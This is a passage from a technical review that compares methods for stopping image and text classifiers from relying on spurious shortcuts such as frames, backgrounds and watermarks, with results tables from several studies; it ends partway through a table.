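The classifier then minimises its loss on the noisy list plus a penalty for any difference between its outputs on the noisy and clean lists. The encoder trains at the same time, with its own loss for reconstructing the image. Pal and colleagues prove that, for small α, this amounts to penalising the classifier's sensitivity to each number in proportion to vⱼ². In their coloured digits, the number for colour had a correlation of about 0.72, so the penalty weights sensitivity to it about 50 times as heavily as sensitivity to a number with a correlation of 0.1.

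The table gives accuracy in percent on test digits with the colours mostly reversed.

| Training images whose colour matches the label | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| 70% | 66.7 | 53.6 | 70.2 |
| 90% | 27.3 | 61.2 | 71.5 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.3 |

SITAR was the only one of the three that worked without examples that contradicted the shortcut. It lowered performance by about 4 points when colour was uninformative and there was no shortcut to remove.

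The gains on photographs were less even. When Pal and colleagues removed every example that contradicted the bias from the training data, SITAR raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA's hair-colour task from 27.5% to 58.9%, but on Waterbirds only from 23.9% to 31.0%. They attribute the smaller gain on Waterbirds to backgrounds too complex for the encoder to separate from the birds. On tissue slides from hospitals not in the training data, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, which is within the variation between runs.

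The assumption holds for the coloured digits because they were designed so that colour predicts the label better than shape does. It could easily fail for moles, because the correlation between frames and malignancy is only about 0.29 in the annotated skin sample. Any lesion feature that correlates more strongly with malignancy would receive more noise than the frame, and SITAR would discourage the classifier from using the lesion.

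## Direct comparisons of the approaches

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose their own datasets, networks and competing methods, so results are hard to compare across papers. A few studies have instead tested several methods under the same conditions.

### Five methods with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits the last layer on balanced data, and Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. P-ClArC projects the shortcut's direction out of the network's activations, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds generated images that contradict the shortcut.

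They used five image datasets, each with two classes and one known shortcut:

- **Squares:** computer-made pictures of a dark or bright red square. The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** celebrity faces from CelebA. The shortcut is how opaque an added watermark is.
- **Blond:** the same faces sorted by hair colour. The shortcut is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue slides with or without breast cancer metastases. The shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
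- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles at an early or later stage of growth. The shortcut is their size.

Every dataset except Follicles came in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images, which left two minority groups of 10 images each. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut feature was evenly split in one class and almost absent from the other, which left one minority group of 10. Each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 1,507 images and at least 117 in every group.

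The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of a network's accuracies on the four groups, in percent. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 50% on the symmetric datasets. In cells with two numbers, the first is for true group labels and the second is for labels found with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. CFKD needs no group labels. The last two rows are averages over the nine datasets, using true labels.

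| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
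| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
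| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. Its lead was much smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC on three.

P-ClArC improved every network, although it had ruined some in earlier experiments. Delzer and Bender continued training the later layers after the projection, which may explain the difference.

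### Why CFKD did best

Eight images are too few to represent a group such as blond men. DFR and Group DRO can only give those eight more weight, and the ClArC methods have to estimate a direction from them. CFKD creates new examples, starting from four edits of every image.

DFR had particular trouble because it had only 32 images, eight from each group. The network had usually memorised them already, so the loss was close to zero and left almost nothing to correct. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network initially got only 82% of them right, average group accuracy rose by 10 points. Group DRO probably had the same problem, since Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that were already trained instead of training with it from the start.

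The comparison also favours CFKD in an important way, because its teacher was a second network trained on data with equally large groups. CFKD therefore benefited from unbiased data that the other methods never received. Delzer and Bender considered extra data an unfair advantage, so they did not give DFR the separate images that Kirichenko and colleagues recommend. Bender is one of CFKD's developers. The results are still good evidence that generated counterexamples help when real ones are scarce and the teacher is reliable.

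On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The experimenters could not find the cause of the drop. The generated slides looked plausible to them, but it takes an expert to judge whether an edit has changed the tissue or only its colour. CFKD also needed the most computation of the methods, so the experimenters could not search widely for better settings.

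### Choosing a model with two validation images

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC require many choices, such as which layer to edit and how strong the penalty should be. Developers try many combinations and keep the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points.

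Suppose a network is right on 40% of a minority group. It gets both validation images right with probability 0.4² = 16%. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%.

In practice the networks make similar errors, so the chance is lower, but trying more settings still makes it more likely that a network wins by luck. A good network can also lose by bad luck, since one that is right 80% of the time has a 36% chance of getting at least one of the two images wrong.

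With P-ClArC on the asymmetric Blond data, editing the first layer worked best on the validation images, but editing the sixth worked best on the test images. Even on symmetric Squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, RR-ClArC scored 7 points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. SpRAy's labels can't be better than the true ones, so the difference must be mostly chance. Delzer and Bender trained only one starting network per dataset, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

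DFR and Group DRO have few settings to tune, so chance has less influence on their results. CFKD uses feedback accuracy instead of the two validation images. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits in which the teacher sees a real change of class.

Finding the groups was also difficult. SpRAy produced no usable labels for either version of Blond, where it tended to sort pictures by background colour instead of gender. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the experimenters outlined clusters by hand, already knowing which shortcut to look for. A developer without that knowledge would probably do worse.

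### Oversampling and separated representations

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens compared oversampling, a data-centred method that repeats images from the smaller groups, with several model-centred methods. One of these was adversarial unlearning. The others were forms of feature disentanglement, which splits the network's representation into one part for the diagnosis and another for the shortcut feature.

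Their encoder turned each image into four numbers, two for each part. Training minimised

classification loss + λ · dependence(diagnosis part, shortcut part).

They tried distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as measures of dependence. The first two are zero only when the parts are statistically independent.

The tasks were to distinguish low from high handwritten digits, to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and to find drusen, a kind of deposit, in retinal scans. The shortcuts were the thickness of the digits, the patient's sex and an artificial image filter. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. The hardest test reversed this link, so 95% of its images had combinations that were rare in training.

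The first three result columns give AUC in percent on this reversed test. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier recovered the shortcut feature from the diagnosis part, with the datasets in the same order. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Shortcut feature recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 80 / 85 / 84 |
| Oversampling | 97 | 84 | 90 | 84 / 67 / 80 |
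| Adversarial unlearning | 96 | 64 | 93 | 59 / 69 / 76 |
| Adversarial + oversampling | 96 | 72 | 92 | 55 / 61 / 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 64 / 76 / 77 |
| Distance correlation + oversampling | 98 | 85 | 98 | 52 / 54 / 55 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 48 / 52 / 53 |
| Mutual information + oversampling | 97 | 84 | 97 | 52 / 50 / 54 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 | 72 / 82 / 88 |
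| MMD + oversampling | 97 | 77 | 93 | 98 / 60 / 96 |

Müller and Berens conclude that distance correlation with oversampling was the most consistent choice. On the X-rays, most of the benefit came from oversampling, which scored 84% alone and 85% in the combination, a difference well within the variation between runs. The combination helped more on the retinal scans, where it raised AUC from 90% to 98% and made the results much steadier. Mutual information did equally well without oversampling, but training took more than eight hours on the digits and 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes on the X-rays for the combination.

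MMD separated the two parts poorly. Müller and Berens suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. The formula may also be a cause, because it measures whether the two parts have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If the two parts were exact copies of each other, the penalty would be about zero even though they would be completely dependent.

The last column also shows that a network can perform well without erasing information about the bias. With oversampling, the network reached an AUC of 97% on the digits and had largely stopped using their thickness, even though thickness was still easy to recover from the diagnosis part.

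How much the methods helped depended on the strength of the bias. On the digits, they made no substantial difference until the link exceeded 85%, but at 98% the best ones added 25 to 30 points of AUC. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

### Bringing a shortcut back

If the information about a shortcut is still in the representation, the network might start using it again. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, developed a way to check this without retraining anything:

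1. Record the activations that enter the network's last layer for a set of labelled images.
2. Within each class, find the direction from the average image with one value of the shortcut feature to the average image with the other. Before doing so, remove half of the variation along the direction that separates the classes.
3. Keep the direction only if the two sets are clearly separated along it and each has at least 20 images.
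4. For every test image, triple its distance from the class average along that direction.
5. Feed the result to the unchanged last layer and measure how far worst-group accuracy falls.

With h for an image's activations, m for the class average and u for the direction, step 4 is

new h = h + 2 · uuᵀ(h − m).

Altering activations along the direction has no effect if the last layer gives that direction no weight, even when the feature is easy to read from the activations. Altering them along random directions lowered worst-group accuracy by about one point at most, so the test measures more than the damage from altering activations.

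Lu and Ji applied it to Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour and SpuCoDogs, in which small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. They included four machine unlearning methods, which are usually used to make a trained model forget particular examples or classes, and adapted them to weaken the link between label and shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent before and after the test, averaged over five runs.

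| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 → 4.5 | 36.7 → 13.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 |
| Retraining on balanced groups | 50.3 → 47.3 | 80.6 → 77.9 | 77.4 → 75.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.0 → 55.3 | 82.6 → 58.9 | 85.6 → 74.8 |
| DFR | 81.3 → 72.1 | 81.7 → 57.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 30.3 → 23.2 | 78.5 → 51.7 | 83.0 → 71.6 |
| NegGrad+, adapted | 38.9 → 10.7 | 81.8 → 46.1 | 70.6 → 34.4 |
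| SCRUB, adapted | 28.3 → 8.4 | 57.2 → 24.4 | 55.8 → 10.0 |
| SalUn, adapted | 20.6 → 7.8 | 82.8 → 53.9 | 68.0 → 23.6 |
| SSD, adapted | 36.8 → 16.7 | 81.1 → 33.3 | 64.6 → 43.6 |

Only retraining on balanced groups lost little accuracy on all three datasets, at most 3 points. Group DRO and DFR lost fairly little on Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs but about 24 points on CelebA. The adapted unlearning methods mostly did worst, even where their starting accuracy looked good. A small loss doesn't make a method the best choice, however. On Waterbirds, Group DRO was still more accurate after the test than balanced retraining was before it.

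With every method except balanced retraining, which this average excludes, the shortcut feature was about as readable within each class as after ordinary training. None of these methods had erased much of it.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Lu and Ji also report how often networks follow the shortcut to the wrong answer on images that contradict it. For DFR on Waterbirds, this rate rose by 38.2 points to 55.4%. Accuracy must therefore be at most 44.6% in at least one group, but the reported worst-group accuracy is 72.1%. DFR may be more vulnerable to the shortcut on Waterbirds than the table suggests.

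The CelebA losses also depend heavily on step 2. The average loss was 32.2 points with half of the class-separating variation removed, but 1.9 points with all of it removed. Part of the effect may therefore come from pushing images towards the wrong hair colour, rather than from reviving a link with gender. Lu and Ji argue that the shortcut is involved, because moving images along the class direction alone produced hardly any additional shortcut errors.

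Another test used skin photographs from ISIC 2019, with date stamps added mainly to training images of melanomas. Accuracy again changed little with balanced retraining but fell 31.8 points with DFR. Group DRO lost less accuracy but classified more stamped images of other lesions as melanoma.

Retraining the last layer on a mixture of normal and altered activations made the NegGrad+ network much more resistant. This resembles A-ClArC, which also adds the artifact's trace during training. Worst-group accuracy on unaltered images rose from 38.9% to 52.8% on Waterbirds but fell from 81.8% to 50.6% on CelebA. A network that passes the test could still have a shortcut that a non-linear change or a change in an earlier layer would bring back.

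### What the comparisons leave out

These studies mostly test two-class image tasks with a single shortcut that the experimenters already knew about. The shortcuts were also unusually strong. Their correlation with the label was 0.96 in Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets and 0.90 in the disentanglement benchmark, compared with about 0.29 for frames and malignancy in the annotated skin sample. A method that works well under such extreme bias may help little when the bias is milder.

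None of the three studies edits the artifact out of the images, and none pastes it onto images of every class. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) includes CutOut among the competing methods, but CutOut hides random patches, so it covers the artifact only by chance. The competing methods were also run with their recommended settings rather than tuned to the data. Bissoto and colleagues did test erasing the background, using their trap sets, but they compared it with adversarial unlearning.

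No published study appears to compare pixel erasure with class-wide insertion of the same artifact. One reason may be that erasure takes more work. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020), an early study of frames and rulers in skin photographs, inserted artifacts because removing them was "a very complicated task".

The closest comparison for images concerns the staining colours of tissue slides, which differ between laboratories. In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) compared normalisation, which removes these differences by converting every slide to the same colours, with random colour changes during training, which are meant to teach the network to ignore colour differences. They trained networks on slides from one medical centre and tested them on slides with different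 staining, covering four tasks and nine laboratories in all.

Tellez and colleagues recommend always varying the colours in training and say that developers can omit colour normalisation with a negligible loss of performance. This favours teaching the model to ignore colour, but they studied unfamiliar colours rather than a shortcut. All the training slides for each task came from one centre, so differences between laboratories could not have predicted the label in training.

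For text, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, came closer to a direct test. Their classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They tried three remedies on 160,000 Wikipedia comments:

- **Blindness** replaces every listed identity term with the same marker, in training and in use.
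- **Counterfactual augmentation** adds copies of the comments with other identity terms swapped in and the labels unchanged.
- **Logit pairing** adds a penalty for any difference between the model's scores for the original comment and the swapped one.

Garg and colleagues report that blindness and logit pairing addressed the problem without harming the classifier's performance. They do not report the same for augmentation. Blindness guarantees equal scores when two sentences differ only by a single word on the list, because the classifier receives identical text. But it can't handle pairs such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where more than one word changes. It also erases differences that matter, since "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight".

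Garg and colleagues swapped identity terms only in comments that already contained one, so this is still not a test of class-wide insertion. The equivalent of pasting frames onto all kinds of moles would be to add identity terms to comments that have none. If comments that mention any identity group are more often toxic, the swapped copies preserve that link. The marker also preserves it, because the classifier can still detect that the comment mentioned a group.

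## Unknown biases and faulty edits

A real photograph of a mole, unlike the images in most tests so far, can contain a frame, a ruler, hair and invisible camera traces at once. A developer may know about only some of these artifacts, and an editing program can damage the image of the lesion while changing them.

### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two shortcuts together. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of city cars have an urban background and, independently, 95% have an urban object such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. Only 0.25% of the images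 contradict both shortcuts.

They tested undersampling as one remedy, using labels for the background, the object, or both. The table shows their results converted to percent accuracy.

| Training | Same mix as in training | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
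| Balanced by object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Balancing the backgrounds solved the background problem but lowered accuracy by 30 points on pictures with a misleading object. Balancing the objects lowered accuracy even more on pictures with a misleading background. Li and colleagues named this effect after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Balancing by both labels avoids the effect but keeps only 1% of the images, which probably explains the low scores in the last row.

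Group DRO and DFR also increased reliance on the unlabelled shortcut, though DFR only slightly. Just Train Twice's results depended on when the first network stopped training. After one pass through the data, that network's answers matched the background in 83% of pictures and the object in 61%. Its mistakes therefore mostly revealed the background shortcut, and the second network came to rely more on the object. After two passes, the first network's answers matched each shortcut about 71% of the time, and the second network came to rely more on the background.

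The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to every test picture lowered a standard network's overall accuracy from 76.4% to 51.0% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 30 points. For a network trained on restyled pictures, which should reduce reliance on texture, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points. But the test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the difference between the two networks is three pictures.

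Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each kind of edit. A small classifier estimates which kind of edit a test image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this method reached 91% accuracy when both shortcuts were misleading. However, developers have to know what kinds of shortcut the data contain.

### A linear model of the effect

Three years later, *MiMu* (2025) still listed the interaction of several shortcuts as an open question. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, answers it for a simple linear model. There are two equally common labels, and the core feature and every shortcut each point to one of them. If a feature agrees with the label in a share u of the training examples, its weight is

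ln(u / (1 − u)).

This weight is the logarithm of the odds that the feature is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, as the frame did for malignancy, so their logarithms add. The model's score on an example is the total weight of the features that point to the correct label minus the total weight of those that point to the wrong one. The answer is right if the score is above zero.

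Coverage is the set of shortcuts that the training edits address. If a developer randomises a shortcut in every training image, it agrees with the label half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and it has no effect on the prediction.

Suppose a core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time (weight 1.39), one shortcut agrees 90% of the time (weight 2.20), and another agrees 85% of the time (weight 1.73). The table gives the scores for examples in which the core feature is right.

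| Which shortcut misleads | Neither randomised | First randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +5.32 | +3.12 | +1.39 |
| Only the first | +0.92 | +3.12 | +1.39 |
| Only the second | +1.85 | −0.35 | +1.39 |
| Both | −2.55 | −0.35 | +1.39 |

At first, the model is right when only the second shortcut misleads, because the core and the first shortcut together outweigh it. Randomising the first shortcut takes away that support, and the core alone is too weak, so the answer becomes wrong. In general, covering a helpful shortcut with weight s turns a group from right to wrong exactly when

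0 < the group's score ≤ s.

The lowest score in the table still improves, from −2.55 to −0.35. Alavi proves that in this model, covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but the model can still get more groups wrong. In the example, randomising the first shortcut raises the number of groups it gets wrong from one to two, while worst-group accuracy stays at zero.

Developers may not have to cover every shortcut, because the model classifies every group correctly once the core feature outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined. If the second shortcut agreed with the label only 60% of the time, its weight would be 0.41, and randomising the first would be enough. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* takes a similar approach. It first identifies which shortcuts are relevant, then uses them to build a robust model.

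The UrbanCars results fit this model surprisingly well. Once the backgrounds are balanced, they should no longer matter, so a picture with a misleading object should be equally difficult on either background. Accuracy on such pictures was 56.2% on one background and 56.8% on the other. After balancing by object instead, the corresponding accuracies were 32.9% and 30.7%.

The calculation assumes that every training image is edited. When Alavi edited only half of the images in a simulation, the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted declines occurred. Targeted data augmentation with p = 0.5 also leaves some images unedited, so it would probably produce a milder version of the effect.

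### Edits that change the core feature

An edit is faulty if it changes the core feature but the example keeps its old label. For instance, a program that removes a ruler from a photo might also smooth away the irregular edge of the melanoma beneath it, leaving a harmless-looking mole labelled "malignant".

Automatic editors can make such mistakes often. Alavi tried InstructPix2Pix, an AI model that edits pictures according to written instructions, on pictures of birds and cars. It visibly altered the main object in 75% to 81% of them. A second AI model then checked whether the object was unchanged, but 39% to 81% of the edits it accepted had altered the object. Some of these changes may have been too small to affect the right answer. Pasting the original object back into the edited picture almost completely solved the problem.

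How many faulty edits can training tolerate? Let p be the share of examples in which the core feature agrees with the label, and δ the share of training edits that are faulty. Each faulty edit reverses the core feature, so after editing, the core agrees with the label in a share

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1).

Let R be the sum of the weights of the uncovered shortcuts. The function σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)) turns this weight back into a probability. The core still outweighs the uncovered shortcuts if its share of agreement is above σ(R), which means that δ must stay below

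δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

With a core feature at 0.95 and one uncovered shortcut at 0.80, σ(R) is 0.80 and the tolerance is 0.15/0.90, or about 17%. A second uncovered shortcut at 0.70 reduces the tolerance to about 5%. With full coverage, R is 0 and σ(R) is 0.5, so the tolerance is 50%. At that point the core feature agrees with the label half the time, so it contains no information about the label.

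Unequal classes reduce the tolerance for faulty edits because the model starts out favouring the more common label. With full coverage and a core feature that is always right, the tolerance equals the share of the smaller class. If 2% of the photographs showed melanomas, 2% faulty edits would be enough to make the model miss them.

### How one faulty edit can ruin a model

The formula applies to data in which features sometimes disagree with the label. The danger is greater when the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label and training continues until the model fits every example.

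A dataset might have a ruler beside every malignant mole and no ruler beside any benign one. The developer randomises frames but doesn't know about the rulers. One edit accidentally makes a melanoma look benign and keeps the label "malignant". To fit this example, the model has to call a benign-looking mole beside a ruler malignant. It will then also call a real benign mole beside a ruler malignant, because the training data has no examples of benign moles with rulers to correct it.

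In the linear model the result can be even worse. Training favours the solution that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The faulty example and a genuine one can push the model's weight on the lesion in opposite directions and cancel out, so that the model relies only on the ruler. In Alavi's simulation, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, when the model fitted that example.

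Adding a single real image of a benign mole with a ruler would make the model rely partly on the lesion again. Developers can also penalise large weights or stop training early, so that the model doesn't have to fit the faulty example.

### Tests on images

Alavi tested the theory on neural networks that learned to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. Each photograph could have a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, and each artifact matched the label 95% of the time. With ordinary training, accuracy was 99.2% on similar test images but 0% in the worst group. Randomising all four artifacts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

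Alavi also tried every other combination. Accuracy in a group fell by 33 points on average when a newly covered shortcut had been helping that group and another shortcut still misled the model. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction.

Contrary to prediction, groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered lost 8.5 points when further shortcuts were covered. These losses came from animals the network could not recognise without the remaining shortcuts. Faulty edits also had a more gradual effect than in the linear model. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% as the share of faulty edits rose to 30%, with no sudden collapse.

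Learning to ignore some artifacts did not teach the networks to ignore others. Alavi added four more artifacts but randomised only the original four. Accuracy then fell by 42 points in groups where only the new artifacts were misleading.

A second test used a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as an additional shortcut. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose by much more, from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised and 98.2% with both. The Whac-A-Mole effect occurs in this dataset, but it would be a poor reason to leave a known shortcut in place.

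Faulty edits did more harm. When Alavi randomised only the background and pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the training images, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had calculated a tolerance of 10% in advance, which was too high because the calculation left out the small share of waterbirds. The corrected tolerance was 3%, or 21% with both shortcuts covered. The corrected figures match the results, but Alavi derived them after seeing the first prediction fail.

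Faulty edits did more harm when training also penalized the network for giving different answers to the original and edited images. When 10% of the edits were faulty, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. This is likely because the penalty trains the network to treat two different birds as the same.

### Finding and checking the edits

Alavi turns these results into a procedure called PEEL, for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn:

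1. Propose kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to held-out images and have a validator reject those that seem to alter the core feature.
3. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the model's scores, and keep those that change them more than harmless edits do, such as mirroring the picture.
4. Check a sample of the accepted edits of each kind, and drop any kind with too many faulty ones.
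5. Retrain the model on edited images with their original labels, then repeat until no new kind of edit passes step 3.

PEEL measures scores instead of counting changed predictions because several shortcuts can support the same answer. With eight artifacts in the cat and dog pictures, changing one rarely changed the prediction, since the other seven still supported the original answer. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while PEEL found all eight. Counterfactual bias insertion also counts changed predictions, so a low count doesn't prove that a model ignores an artifact.

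A second version of PEEL works without a list of candidates by comparing pictures that the model classifies wrongly or with low confidence to pictures it classifies with high confidence. AI models describe both sets and suggest differences, such as a forest in the background. The program then either chooses a matching edit from a prepared library or has an image generator make one.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Spawrious contains computer-generated dog pictures in which breed is correlated with landscape. One version links each breed to one landscape, and the other links groups of breeds to groups of landscapes. Group DRO and DFR use group labels.

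| Method | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| PEEL, listed edits | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| PEEL, edits chosen from library | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |
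| Group DRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |

PEEL did better with exact edits than both methods that use group labels. But its library contained only the operations that matched the shortcuts in these datasets, so the program only had to select the right edit. A developer with an unfamiliar collection of skin photographs would not have such a library.

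Generated edits are closer to that situation, and they did much worse. They beat ordinary training on five of the six datasets, but they beat the better of the two label-based methods on only one. Edits that altered the object weren't the main cause, since they made up at most 0.3% of the edited training images that Alavi could check. More often, the edit failed to change the shortcut. On the bird and car pictures, only 14% to 43% of accepted test edits changed the type of background, although not all of them were meant to. On CelebA, the checks removed the direct edit of gender in one run, leaving an edit that added or removed beards and an irrelevant one about sports stadiums. In the other two runs, the checks removed every edit.

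PEEL also gives an upper bound on the model's error rate on validly edited images. Apart from allowances for sampling error, the bound is

error rate on ordinary images + (share of predictions changed by accepted edits) / (1 − share of faulty edits).

The bound assumes that the validator doesn't favour edits of particular images, such as those that are easy for the model. On the birds with watermarks, the bound was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was below 2%. The bound doesn't cover shortcuts that none of the edits address.

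### Why edited text often helped little

Counterfactual editing of text deliberately changes the core feature along with the label, so its problem is edits that cover too few of the features that matter, rather than faulty edits in Alavi's sense. Joshi and He tested this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* with sentence pairs from SNLI. They sorted people's edits by type and trained a separate model on each. Every training set had 1,400 pairs. Half the pairs were edited in each set except the first, which had only unedited pairs. The figures are percent accuracy on pairs edited in different ways.

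| Training pairs | Single words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Single words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Models did well on the type of edit they had trained on, but on other types they often did worse than models trained on unedited data. Legitimate clues that the edits never change look irrelevant in the training data. For example, a model trained on edits that change "eating" to "drinking" may fail when "two children" becomes "three children". Joshi and He prove that, for a linear model, training on edits can be worse than training on unedited data if the edits change too little of the legitimate evidence.

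With the number of pairs fixed, mixing more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI. Adding more pairs helped less, presumably because people kept making the same kinds of change. Edited pairs were better than unedited ones only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa, the stronger of two language models, reached 73.8% on MultiNLI after training on unedited pairs and 70.0% after training on edited ones. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had also found that adding edited data was no better than adding a similar amount of unedited data.

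The edits even strengthened an existing artifact. Hypotheses with words such as "not" were more often contradictions after editing than before, probably because inserting a negation is an easy way to create a contradiction. On MultiNLI pairs in which a negation word pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was 55.7% with edited pairs in the training data and 63.3% without them.

### Why data alone can't identify the shortcut

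It would be convenient if an algorithm could find every shortcut by itself. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone are not enough. Their example uses coloured digits with two possible labels. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. There are at least two ways such data could arise:

- Shape is the core feature and determines the label, with 25% errors. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
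- Colour is the core feature and determines the label, with 15% errors. Shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another.

If the two environments are the same size, the pooled data are identical under both stories. Both features agree with the label in 63.75% of images, only the shape in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. No algorithm can determine from these four percentages which story is true, however many images it has.

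Lin and colleagues created both datasets and changed the link between the label and the spurious feature in the test images. The table gives test accuracy in percent. EIIL uses an ordinary network to guess which environment each image came from.

| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
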